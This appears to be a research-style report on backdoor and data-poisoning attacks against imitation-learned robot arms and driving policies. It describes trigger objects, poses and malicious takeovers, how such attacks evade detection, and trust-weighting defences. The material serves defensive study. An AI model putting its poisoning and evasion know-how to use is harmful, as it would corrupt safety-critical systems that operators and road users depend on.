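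The older methods that the team ran for comparison are more relevant to operators. One of them, GoBA, uses an ordinary object as the trigger without changing the instruction, and trains on poisoned and clean demonstrations together. With 1% poisoning, the robots completed the attacker's task in only about 13% of triggered runs, but they failed their original task in about 80%. Unpoisoned models failed in 13% of runs with the same object in view. In one set of tasks that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, the robots nearly always moved toward the trigger object, and many picked it up, but most failed before placing it on the plate.

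Poisoning 1% of the data can therefore be enough to disrupt a robot but too little to control it. GoBA was also easier to notice than the racing-game attack. Without the trigger, the success rate was almost nine percentage points below published results for unpoisoned models, though the test conditions may have differed. For one model on the longest tasks, the rate fell from 94.5% to 58.2%, which a company would surely notice.

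Huang and colleagues then tested their full method on a real robot arm, using two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. When the trigger, a blue cup, was in the scene, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its own task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for the unpoisoned policy. The 46 hijackings are stronger evidence of a backdoor than the 72 failures, because the robot failed 40% of the time even without the cup, but it is unlikely to pick up the wrong cup and place it on a plate by accident.

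### What an operator at the controls could reproduce

In some cases, a small share of bad demonstrations can be enough to corrupt a policy, and the policy can still perform normally in ordinary tests. Both results should also hold for takeovers, because they depend on how a policy learns from examples and not on how someone made the examples. The percentages in these experiments are much less likely to apply to takeovers.

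One reason is that a driver or teleoperator can't add a trigger word to a stored instruction or a trigger square to a stored image, though someone who uploads whole episodes to an open dataset can do both. An operator can move an arm into an unusual pose before making a mistake, so the trigger in *State Backdoor* is the most realistic for someone who has only the controls. A driver might do something similar by taking over at a particular speed or position in the lane. But ordinary driving covers most speeds and positions, so honest data would probably contradict the poisoned examples.

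The other possible trigger is a physical object. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks on VLAs, concludes from work on GoBA that a few mislabeled interactions with real objects can hijack a policy. A teleoperator in the same room could put a mug on the table before each malicious correction. A customer could have a friend drive ahead in a car with a sticker on it. A remote operator would have to wait for a suitable object to appear.

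Editing also produces recordings that could not occur in a real flight. Dasgupta's attack changes the recorded action but not the flight that followed, so the lander appears to fire the wrong engine and still glide toward the pad. If someone had fired that engine during the flight, the craft would have veered off, and the attacker would have taken the next wrong action in a situation that an honest policy seldom reaches. A live attacker would therefore record fewer wrong actions along the normal route than an editor would in the same number of episodes. But live recordings are physically consistent, so a filter that looks for mismatches between commands and motion would not catch them.

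Research on defenses often relies on edited data as well. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) simulates bad demonstrations by adding random noise to stored actions or sensor readings, reversing rewards or shuffling the order of events. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. But random actions were the weaker attack in both Alipanah's experiments and those of Guo and colleagues, so a defense that copes with noisy actions might fail against an operator who makes the same deliberate mistake every time.

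The poisoned shares in these experiments are also hard to apply to takeovers, because some training methods give takeovers extra weight. Suppose that 30 of Bühler and Schutera's 323 episodes had been takeovers, including the three poisoned ones, and that all the episodes were equally long. Plain behavior cloning would give the poisoned episodes 0.9% of the training weight. Intervention Weighted Regression, which draws half of each batch from takeovers, would give them 5%. A live attack could therefore be stronger than its share of the episodes suggests.

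Honest operators could weaken the attack by correcting the failures it causes, but these experiments each train a policy on a fixed dataset, with no corrections between rounds of training. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing recovery when they retrained a poisoned simulated robot on clean demonstrations. After 5,000 training steps, the trigger still produced the attacker's task in 73.4% of runs, down from 86.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that after similar retraining, their industrial arm still made the mistake the attacker intended in three or four of five triggered runs. Clean demonstrations don't contain the trigger, so they don't show the policy what to do when it appears. An operator who saw a triggered failure and took over would provide that example, but might not do so often enough to matter if the trigger were rare.

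### The missing experiment

Some studies of live takeovers include bad operators, but not malicious ones. MEGA-DAgger, a 2023 method described in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), learns from several experts who may be imperfect. It discards unsafe demonstrations and resolves conflicts between corrections. Luo and colleagues tested simulated operators who took over at random or acted badly after taking control. None of these operators chose their takeovers to influence the next policy.

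A direct test would run the usual loop and give one operator secret instructions to cause a particular failure. The clothes-folding robot in *DeMaVLA* would suit this test because it already learns from takeovers and a badly folded shirt is harmless. The malicious operator could fold one sleeve the wrong way whenever a shirt had a certain pattern, and behave normally with every other garment. The other operators would not know about the attack.

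Four versions of the experiment would help to separate the causes of any damage:

1. Every operator is honest.
2. One operator is careless and makes as many bad corrections as the attacker, but at random.
3. One operator is malicious and makes the bad corrections on the robot.
4. Every operator is honest, and the researchers then edit the recordings so that they contain the attacker's wrong actions.

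Comparing the malicious operator with the careless one would measure the effect of intent. Comparing the live attack with the edited one would show how far results such as those of Zhang and colleagues overstate or understate the danger. All four policies should be tested on the patterned shirts, including the one trained on honest operators' demonstrations, because an unusual pattern may cause failures by itself, as the invented word did.

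The experiment would need several rounds of retraining, because the second or third could undo the damage or make it worse. It would also need more trials than most of the robot studies ran. Detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 30% takes about 60 trials per version at the usual standards of statistical confidence, and smaller effects take many more. Repeating the test with different training methods would multiply the number of trials, but it would show whether giving takeovers extra weight in training strengthens an attack.

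Withheld takeovers are worth testing separately. *DeMaVLA* treats the rate of human intervention as a practical signal of whether the robot needs more corrections, so if an operator let bad folds pass without intervening, the company might stop collecting corrections before the fault was fixed.

Much of this could start in simulation. Researchers could adapt the software operators used by Luo and colleagues or by Zhu and colleagues into an attacker that chooses when to do harm. They could also use Kelly and colleagues' driving task, with a simulated attacker who steers too close to one kind of parked car. Only tests with human volunteers could show how well people carry out such a plan and how soon their honest colleagues notice.

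## Can a malicious takeover be told from an honest mistake or preference?

A recording of a takeover seldom shows why it happened. Suppose a driver takes over at a green light and brakes. The driver may be trying to poison the training data, but may also have seen a cyclist about to run the red light, looked at the wrong signal or felt ill. In Pittsburgh, where many drivers let one oncoming car turn left as the light changes, the braking could be a courtesy. The pedal and steering data could look nearly identical in every case. Detecting malice therefore requires finding patterns across many takeovers, and honest operators differ so much that their patterns can look suspicious too.

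### How much honest operators differ

Many takeovers have no safety reason. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people driving with Level 2 assistance. They wanted to study drivers who stayed in their lane or kept following another car, so they removed takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at something the system couldn't handle, such as a red light. They also removed unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), an earlier study, sorts 739 takeovers by 16 Tesla and Cadillac drivers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive takeovers.

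Timing varies just as widely. Wang and Zhou cite a finding that drivers needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over in non-critical situations. Zhu and colleagues list distraction among the reasons for late takeovers, and some of their own supervisors took over too late to prevent a crash.

Some people also take over far more than others. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience taught a robot arm to hang up a mug. In the first round, human control made up 34.6% of one operator's recordings and about 16% of the other two's. An unusually high rate of takeovers may therefore mean only that someone is new to the job or cautious.

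The corrections themselves are often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a learned value function to score the actions of their eight participants, all of whom had operated robots remotely before. Depending on the participant, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the human stepped in. A filter that rejected every correction scoring no higher than the robot's action would have thrown out between 30% and 48% of this honest data. (Some of those corrections may have been sound, because the value function favors the solution it was trained with and may give a low score to a different one that also works.)

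People also seem to perform worse during takeovers than when they demonstrate a whole task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that finishing a task needed, on average, 3.16 times as many steps after a human's takeover action as after the best action. For demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. An operator's demonstrations are therefore a misleading standard for judging the same person's takeovers.

In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm after five minutes of practice. How well the robot learned depended on the quality of each person's feedback, not the amount. The participants knew they sometimes failed to fix a mistake, so the system let them press a button to exclude a stretch of bad behavior from training. With this button, the robots succeeded in 90–94% of trials across four tasks, compared with 80–92% for Intervention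 Weighted Regression, and the less skilled teachers benefited most. A malicious teacher could use the same button to exclude good behavior, and the log would look like a tired or struggling beginner's.

### Correcting for a person's habits

Some honest errors are regular enough for a program to learn and undo. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD*, built such a program for a driving simulator. Participants watched 16 prerecorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show how they would have corrected the car. A route planner and a controller supplied the right answer at every moment, so the program could compare each person's steering with it. If a is the angle the person chose and o is the right one, a neural network learns to predict the difference

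d = o − a.

When the person later teaches the car something new, training uses a + d, their steering plus the network's predicted correction, instead of a alone. For example, someone who habitually turns too far might choose 45° where 30° is right, so the network would predict −15° and the training label would become 30°. The network predicts the correction from the steering just before and after each moment, plus a short numerical profile of the person.

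Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 others, whose labels it improved by 37.6%. They then taught the car to drive to a large orange ball without hitting anything, and it reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with plain DAgger. The advantage tended to be greater for participants whose steering lagged more. The profiles correlated only moderately with how far people over- or under-corrected (0.47) and how early or late they steered (0.49), and weakly with video game experience (0.19). A company that used such profiles to judge its operators might partly be measuring how much they had played video games.

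MIND MELD corrects errors without knowing why people make them, but it assumes that each person errs in the same predictable way across tasks. Schrum and colleagues expect habits to change over longer periods. A malicious operator could also steer normally during the 16 calibration drives and get an honest person's profile. The network would then have no basis for correcting a sudden needless turn, because the operator made none during calibration.

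*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) treats each recorded action as an approximation of what the person meant, and needs no calibration drives or profiles. It considers every alternative within a radius Δ of the recorded action, usually 0.4 after scaling the actions to a maximum of 1. The policy learns to choose confidently among these alternatives, which leads it to the simplest behavior that stays close to what people did. The method is ordinary behavior cloning when Δ = 0, and the policy loses important details when Δ is too large.

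Twenty people each spent two minutes teaching a real robot arm to play air hockey by steering it with a joystick, and they sometimes missed the puck. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. Over 50 rounds of training and testing per method, the robot hit the puck significantly more often when trained with their method than with behavior cloning or two methods designed for noisy teachers.

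The method assumes that everyone is trying to teach the same task. Sagheb and Losey warn that if people have different goals, it will probably settle on one of them. Malicious takeovers could also pull it toward a compromise. Suppose honest drivers brake at 0.6 of full strength for a fallen cyclist and malicious ones don't brake. With Δ = 0.4, the method would allow values from 0.2 to 1 for the honest drivers and up to 0.4 for the malicious ones. Braking at 0.3 fits both, so the policy could learn to brake half as hard as the honest drivers did.

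### Five warning signs and their innocent explanations

**Disagreement with other operators.** If 20 drivers brake for a fallen cyclist and one coasts, the driver who coasts stands out. *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, uses this idea to weight each demonstration between 0 and 1, giving low weights to those that make the learned behavior less consistent. The paper calls the rejected demonstrations "adversarial", but they include mistakes caused by fatigue or lack of knowledge, such as making tea without adding water. The user must also specify in advance how many demonstrations are trustworthy. With 20 demonstrations and a setting of 18, the method removes a total weight of 2 even if all 20 are good.

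An honest operator may disagree with the rest because of local custom, a different but equally good technique or a hazard that the others missed. With enough operators, some will be outliers by chance. If honest operators' average braking followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations from the mean would flag about 27 of every 10,000 honest operators. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a similar threshold for lateness would probably flag more.

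Comparing a driver's takeovers with their own past ones can reveal a change in behavior, but the change may have an innocent cause. A driver who starts braking at a junction after months of passing it smoothly may have been recruited by an attacker, or may now be driving with a new child in the car. Fatigue, practice, an unfamiliar car and a software update can also change how a person takes over. In *I3L*, one operator's share of recordings with human control fell from 34.6% at the start to a cumulative 19.9% after three rounds, partly because the robot was improving. If an attacker behaves badly from the first day, there is no earlier good behavior to compare against. The comparison also requires a record for each person, which a company can't build from anonymous clips.

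Takeovers that make things more dangerous are normal on real roads, so added danger alone doesn't show malice. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a car was closing in on the one in front when the driving assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

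The main reason is probably that braking takes time to work. Suppose a car is 30 meters behind another and closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is six seconds. If the driver's braking has had no effect after one second, the gap is 25 meters and the time to collision is five seconds. The time to collision then starts to rise only when the car is slowing by more than 1 m/s² relative to the one in front. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. A fairer test would be whether the car would have done better without the takeover, but the recording alone can't show that.

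**A driver's stated reason may not fit the recording.** A driver might report a critical takeover although the data show an open road. But some Tesla drivers tap any answer, so a mismatch may mean only that the driver was in a hurry. The recording can also be wrong. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which a car was rapidly approaching another. In 97 of them, the relevant vehicle was visible on video but missing, delayed or inconsistent in the recorded signals. A program that compared the driver's answer with those signals might flag a truthful report as false.

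Even much richer recordings often contain no sign that a takeover is coming. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined video of the road and the driver with radar, vehicle and route data from drives that included 1,793 takeovers. When they hid the driver's inputs and ended each recording before the takeover began, none of their models predicted takeovers much better than the base rate. A reviewer who can also watch what happens next has more information, but the result still suggests that filming drivers' faces, which intrudes considerably on their privacy, might add little evidence of why they intervened.

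Takeovers can cluster in time or place because several people are attacking together, for example by all braking at one junction in the same week. A faded lane marking, low sun or a bad software update can also cause a cluster, and these are the problems that takeovers are supposed to reveal. Clusters also occur by chance. If junctions average two takeovers a week and the takeovers are independent, about 11 of every 10,000 junctions will have eight or more in a given week. The number of drivers involved helps narrow down the cause. Eight takeovers by eight unconnected drivers suggest a problem with the road or the software. If one driver made all eight, it could be an attack, or the driver may just pass through the junction on a regular commute.

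Combining the signs is of limited help, because an honest person who shows one tends to show the others. A new operator is likely to disagree with colleagues, change behavior quickly and make some situations worse. A patient attacker could avoid most of the signs by behaving normally except when the trigger appears.

### Malicious and expert routes in two small worlds

Alipanah tried to separate malicious demonstrations from expert ones without giving the program any labels. The demonstrations came from the attacks on CliffWorld and the four-room grid, in which a smaller ε forced the attacker to imitate the expert more closely. One part of a neural network compressed each route into a list of 64 or 128 numbers, and a second part was trained to reconstruct the moves from that list and the squares visited. If malicious routes follow different patterns, their lists should also differ. Alipanah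 reduced the lists to two dimensions and plotted them.

In the four-room grid, the expert's routes formed a separate group. The malicious routes lay farther from it as ε grew, so the attackers who imitated the expert most closely were also the closest on the plot. In CliffWorld, malicious and expert routes overlapped significantly, with the expert's routes split into several small groups and malicious ones scattered nearby. The separation was worse in the world where malicious demonstrations had done more damage. Alipanah concludes that the reliability of detection "is not guaranteed" and recommends learning methods that can tolerate malicious data.

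Even the clear result, from the four-room grid, is weaker than it looks. The plots include attackers with ε as high as 300, but the experiments that measured damage there went only up to 30, so some of the most distant points represent much cruder attacks than the ones tested for damage. The thesis also gives no detection or false-alarm rates for this test, only plots colored by the known source of each route. Most importantly, the plots compare malicious routes only with a good expert's. They include no clumsy, tired or unusually cautious operators, so they can't show whether the method detects malice or just any departure from expert behavior.

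### Five malicious operators among 10,000

Even a test much better than any of these signs would mostly flag honest people, because malicious operators are presumably rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 operators, of whom five are malicious. Its test catches 90% of malicious operators and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

- Malicious operators flagged: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- Honest operators flagged: 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

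Of the 10,000 operators, the test flags about 104, of whom four or five are malicious. A flagged operator therefore has about a 4% chance of being malicious. To raise that chance to 50%, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest operator in 2,200. If none of the 10,000 were malicious, it would still flag about 100.

The test is useful for deciding which data to examine first. Being flagged raises the chance that an operator is malicious from one in 2,000 to about one in 23. If each operator has contributed 50 one-minute recordings, watching all of them would take more than 8,000 hours, but watching those of the flagged operators would take about 87. The company could leave the flagged operators' recordings, about 1% of its data, out of training until someone has reviewed them. The loss could be greater for rare situations, where an unusual operator may have supplied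 one of the few honest examples. The remaining data could still include malicious recordings. If the test has an independent 90% chance of catching each of the five attackers, there is a 41% chance that it misses at least one.

The same flag can't justify accusing a worker. An employer who acted on it would fire about 22 honest people for every malicious one. A second test with the same error rates would leave about four malicious people and one honest one, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. Suppose half of the honest people who failed the first test also failed the second, for instance because they were new to the job. About 50 honest people would then remain alongside the four malicious ones, and a person flagged twice would still have less than an 8% chance of being malicious.

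Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If a company ran the test every month and the test's mistakes were independent, more than 1,100 honest operators would be flagged at least once in a year. If the mistakes came from operators' lasting habits, the test would keep flagging the same 100 or so honest people, and their repeated flags could look like mounting evidence against them.

The 90% figure is also a generous assumption, because a company with no confirmed malicious takeovers has no real cases to measure it against. Researchers could hire people to stage attacks, but a real attacker who learned about the test could change tactics to avoid it. Honest operators might also change their behavior. For example, a safety driver who lost shifts after a false alarm might hesitate before the next takeover, when someone could be in front of the car.

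## How do learning methods estimate which operators to trust?

Honest operators differ in skill, and a company would want to learn something from nearly all of them, so a yes-or-no flag is of limited use in training. Several methods instead give each operator i a graded score, which could serve as a trust weight w_i in the weighted behavior-cloning loss.

Finding w_i is difficult because a company must know the right actions to count each operator's mistakes, but it relies on operators it can trust to learn those actions. Learning methods usually estimate the right actions and each operator's reliability together.

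### Observers who disagree about a patient

The idea comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes about patients, even when nobody knows the true answers. Their method alternates between two steps, which the software documentation of Toloka, a data-labeling company, describes as follows:

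1. Estimate the probability of each possible answer from what everyone said and from how often each person errs.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by comparing his or her answers with those probabilities.

Suppose operators A, B and C each decide whether to brake or coast in the same four situations. The first estimate for each situation is the share of operators who chose to brake.

| Situation | A | B | C | Votes for braking | Chance that braking is right, after one round |
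|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen cyclist | brake | brake | coast | 67% | 81% |
| Green light, empty road | coast | coast | brake | 33% | 19% |
| Pedestrian stepping out | brake | brake | brake | 100% | 89% |
| Plastic bag in the lane | coast | brake | coast | 33% | 32% |

The round begins with the second step. A's four answers have estimated chances of being right of 67%, 67%, 100% and 67%, so A's estimated accuracy is their average, 75%. B's is 67% and C's is 58%, calculated the same way. The method then returns to the first step and recalculates the answers. For the fallen cyclist, A's vote counts 3 to 1 for braking and B's counts 2 to 1 for braking, while C's counts 1.4 to 1 for coasting. The combined odds for braking are 3 × 2 / 1.4, or about 4.3 to 1, which is an 81% chance that braking is right. In the next round, C's estimated accuracy falls to 49% because C disagreed with the other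 two about both the cyclist and the green light.

(The example uses one accuracy per person and treats braking and coasting as equally likely beforehand. The full method estimates how common each answer is, and keeps separate error rates for each true answer, so it can distinguish someone who brakes too often from someone who coasts too often.)

By the fourth round, C's estimated accuracy has dropped to 38%, so C's decision to coast counts as evidence for braking. The estimated chance that braking for the plastic bag is right rises to 62%, although two of the three operators coasted. Four situations are far too few to make this estimate meaningful, but the example shows how the method can overrule a majority, and how an early judgment about one operator can change the answer for a different situation.

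The outcome also depends on the starting estimate. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) computes a better starting estimate before the rounds begin, and proves that the combined method learns nearly as fast from additional data as any method could. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that a version of the original procedure also estimates people's abilities accurately, though its comparison with majority voting found both advantages and pitfalls.

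Takeovers rarely provide data like those in the table. The model extends easily to cases where each person judges only some of the items, according to the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics. But the model still requires several people to judge the same items, and two drivers almost never meet the same cyclist at the same distance and speed.

### ILEED: one policy and many levels of skill

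*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILEED, a method that compares each person with a shared policy instead of with other people's votes. It trains the policy and estimates each demonstrator's expertise at the same time. A demonstrator is anyone who supplies recorded actions, including an operator making corrections.

Expertise can vary with the situation. A neural network turns each situation s into a list of numbers f(s), which represents the skills it requires. Each demonstrator i has a list ω_i of the same length, which represents how good that person is at each skill. The expertise of demonstrator i in situation s is

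ρ = σ(f(s) · ω_i),

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. For instance, if parking has the list (1, 0), merging has (0, 1) and a driver has (2, −2), the driver's expertise is 0.88 at parking and 0.12 at merging. Nobody names the skills in advance. Training finds whatever lists best explain the recordings.

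ILEED then assumes that a person acts well with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. With |A| possible actions, the probability that demonstrator i takes action a is

ρ · π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|.

Training adjusts the policy π and all the lists to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. If every ρ were 1, this would be ordinary behavior cloning.

A low expertise score reduces a person's influence on the policy because the model treats odd actions from that person as more likely. Suppose there are four possible actions, and the policy currently gives coasting a probability of 5%. The model gives a driver with an expertise of 0.8 a 9% probability of coasting, and a driver with 0.2 a 21% probability. If each is recorded coasting once, the first driver's recording pushes up the policy's probability of coasting about nine times as strongly as the second's.

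ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. Its most striking result came from a small simulated world with moving obstacles, where the best possible score was about 1. Of ten simulated demonstrators, one acted well 99% of the time and the other nine only 1%. ILEED scored 0.91 and behavior cloning scored 0.18. But ILEED also led by 0.94 to 0.63 when all ten demonstrators were competent, so its skill estimates can't explain the whole difference. The poor demonstrators also chose actions at random, which is exactly how ILEED models them.

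The gains from human data were smaller. Six people used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. An earlier study had rated two of them as better, two as okay and two as worse. Beliaev and colleagues trained on seven combinations of their recordings. On average, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a version of behavior cloning with memory. With all six people's recordings, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

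In a separate test on chess endgames, Beliaev and colleagues divided players into five groups by rating. ILEED ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings, but its estimates ranged only from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, so it would be risky to treat such a score as a direct measure of ability.

Only one of the four sets of experiments let expertise vary with the situation, because doing so did not improve the results in the other three. In that experiment, three simulated demonstrators had to cross three rooms in a row, and each was an expert in a different room. When they acted well only 10% of the time in the other rooms, the best demonstrator scored 0.58, while ILEED scored 0.80 by combining what each did well. A method like this could in principle rely on a driver's actions on highways but not in car parks.

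The assumption that poor behavior is random matters most for takeovers. For continuous actions such as steering, ILEED assumes that a poor driver's actions center on the right angle but vary more than a good driver's. This doesn't describe a driver who always turns ten degrees too far, or one who always brakes at the same green light. *MIND MELD* was designed to correct errors like the first driver's, but it needs calibration drives where the correct steering is already known. Beliaev and colleagues list more complex kinds of poor behavior as future work.

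### LEOS-IL: predicting who produced each action

LEOS-IL, published in November 2026, drops the assumption that poor behavior is random and allows it to be as regular as good behavior. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators share the same two kinds of behavior, one good and one poor, and differ only in how often they use each. The expertise α_i of demonstrator i is the share of their recorded actions that are good.

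The method first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator took a given action in a given situation. The company knows who the demonstrator was, so nobody has to label actions as good or bad. The prediction is informative about an action's quality because skilled people take good actions more often.

Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, with expertise of 0.9 and 0.1. A good action then has a 90% chance of coming from the first, and a poor action has a 10% chance. If x is the probability that an action is good, and p is the probability that the first demonstrator produced it, then

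p = 0.1 + 0.8x.

A prediction of p = 0.7 therefore means x = 0.75. Pan and colleagues call x the optimality score. They build a general version of this conversion into the network, so training it to predict identities also trains it to produce optimality scores.

The conversion requires everyone's expertise, which is unknown at first. The method starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9 and repeats two steps:

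1. Train the network with the current expertise estimates, which gives an optimality score for every recorded action.
2. Set each person's expertise to the share of his or her actions that score above 0.5.

If 3,700 of a person's 5,000 actions score above 0.5, the method sets that person's expertise to 0.74. This alternation resembles Dawid and Skene's but doesn't require people to judge the same situations.

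The procedure works only if people differ in skill. If two demonstrators both had an expertise of 0.5, good and poor actions would be equally likely to come from either, so the classifier could not learn to distinguish them by quality. Some random starts also produce almost identical estimates for everyone, even when the real values differ. Pan and colleagues start again if the estimates vary too little.

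In a second stage, the policy practices in simulation and collects the reward

−log(1 − x)

for each action. An action with a score of 0.9 earns 2.3, and one with a score of 0.1 earns about 0.1. The scoring network keeps training as well. It treats the policy's own actions as poor, and repeatedly selects the highest-scoring human actions as its examples of good behavior. Relabeling stops once this selection hardly changes, because by then the policy has become good enough to confuse the network.

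### Six simulated demonstrators

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots that walk, run or swim. Six artificial demonstrators supplied 5,000 samples each. The good actions came from a fully trained policy and the poor ones from an early version of it, so the poor actions were not random. In the first test, the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and half of the samples were good. In the second, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, and only a tenth were good.

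With the wide range, the average error in the expertise estimates was below 0.004 in every task. With the narrow range, it was between 0.03 and 0.13, which is large relative to the small true values. For one of the walking robots, LEOS-IL's estimates ran from 0.18 to 0.29, which was too high, but they still ranked all six demonstrators correctly.

| Simulated robot and test | Behavior cloning | ILEED | Best competing method | LEOS-IL | Trained only on the good samples |
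|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, expertise 0.1–0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Four-legged, expertise 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Two-legged, expertise 0.1–0.9 | 308 | 440 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Two-legged, expertise 0.05–0.15 | 437 | 605 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The last column is the reward for an established imitation method given only the good samples, which a company couldn't pick out in advance. LEOS-IL's reward was close to that or higher.

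The second stage was crucial when nearly everyone performed badly. In the narrow test, between 21% and 57% of the actions that LEOS-IL had marked as good after the first stage were actually poor. After the second stage, between 0.1% and 12% were. When Pan and colleagues switched off the relabeling, the four-legged robot's reward in this test fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

Some of LEOS-IL's lead over ILEED comes from steadier training. On the swimming robot in the wide-range test, ILEED's last five saved policies averaged 17, but its best saved policy scored 345, higher than LEOS-IL's 305. But finding that policy requires a reliable measure of performance, and on the four-legged robot even ILEED's best policy scored only 2,189.

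LEOS-IL also depended on knowing what share of the samples were good, which would be hard to find out in practice. Pan and colleagues gave it the true share, either 50% or 10%. For the four-legged robot in the narrow test, using 20% instead of 10% reduced the reward to 1,757. Using 5% did almost no harm, so a company that didn't know the true share would be safer guessing low.

LEOS-IL was more sensitive to the share of good behavior it assumes in the place where the scores will be used. It needs this share to convert identities to scores, and Pan and colleagues fixed it at 0.5. In the same test, raising it to 0.6 roughly halved the reward, and lowering it to 0.4 made LEOS-IL classify every sample as poor.

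Real operators would also break some of the method's assumptions. A driver who works only at night is easy to identify from the dark images, but the darkness is unrelated to skill. This could mislead LEOS-IL in a real fleet, though not in the simulations, where everyone's samples come from the same two sources. The second stage also needs an environment where the policy can practice, which for a car means a good simulator.

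None of the six demonstrators was trying to deceive. Their poor actions came from a partly trained policy and occurred at random moments rather than moments chosen to do harm. ILEED's tests didn't include deliberate deception either. Both methods are designed for demonstrators of uneven skill, and their results don't directly show how well they handle deceptive ones.

### Which group is the good one?

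Even with perfect data, LEOS-IL can't determine which of its two groups of actions is the good one. Swapping the groups turns an expertise of 0.9 into 0.1 and vice versa, and the swapped version explains the recordings equally well. A policy trained on the swapped version would reproduce the half-trained robot's behavior.

Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few of the labels. If most are backwards, they reverse every score and expertise estimate. Their main experiments used five such queries, and on the four-legged robot one query worked about as well. They describe the method as almost unsupervised, but it needs at least one query.

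One query to the expert is enough only if the sorting is nearly perfect, as it was in the wide-range test. In the narrow-range test, the first stage put 14% of the two-legged robot's samples in the wrong group, so checking one sample at random would have a 14% chance of reversing the whole dataset by mistake. Taking the majority result of five random checks would reduce that chance to about 2%. The expert must also be honest, since a malicious one could reverse the dataset with a few answers.

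Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity. In the example with three operators, reversing all four answers and changing each accuracy from 75% to 25% would explain the votes just as well. Starting from the majority's answers steers the method toward the version in which most people are usually right. ILEED favors whichever behavior is more predictable, because it treats everything else as random noise. Each method therefore relies on either an expert's answer or an assumption about the people, in addition to the recordings, to connect "typical" or "predictable" with "good".

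Learning methods can also base trust on a measured outcome. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score each demonstration instead of each person. The score combines whether the robot could physically follow the demonstrated path with how much reward the path earned. A good operator's poor demonstration can therefore get a low score, but someone has to supply the reward for every recording. Pan and colleagues describe other methods that use a few quality ratings or people's choices between pairs of recordings. Methods could also use a clean reference set to estimate trust.

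### Trainers who are always wrong

Some studies have tested trust scores on people who give wrong answers on purpose, or at least consistently. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, simulated experts compare two recordings of a robot and choose the better one. The method learns a reward R and a trust value α_k for each expert k. The probability that expert k prefers recording 1 to recording 2 is

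σ(α_k · (R₁ − R₂)).

If one recording is better than another by 2 points, an expert with a trust value of 1 prefers the better one 88% of the time, an expert with a value of 0 prefers it half the time, and an expert with a value of −1 prefers it 12% of the time. Training therefore treats the choices of an expert with a value of −1 as evidence for the opposite. The experts don't have to judge the same pair of recordings.

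Hosseini and colleagues' method has the same ambiguity, because reversing the reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To favor the correct version, they start with a reward of zero everywhere, so all the experts have equal influence on the first step and the majority sets the direction. The method found the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, who tended to prefer the worse recording, but it found the reversed reward in all 200 runs with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones.

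In tests of every possible mix of ten reliable and adversarial experts, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and did no better than chance when the numbers were equal. Success also depended on the initial rewards. When Hosseini and colleagues started from large random rewards, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts out of four.

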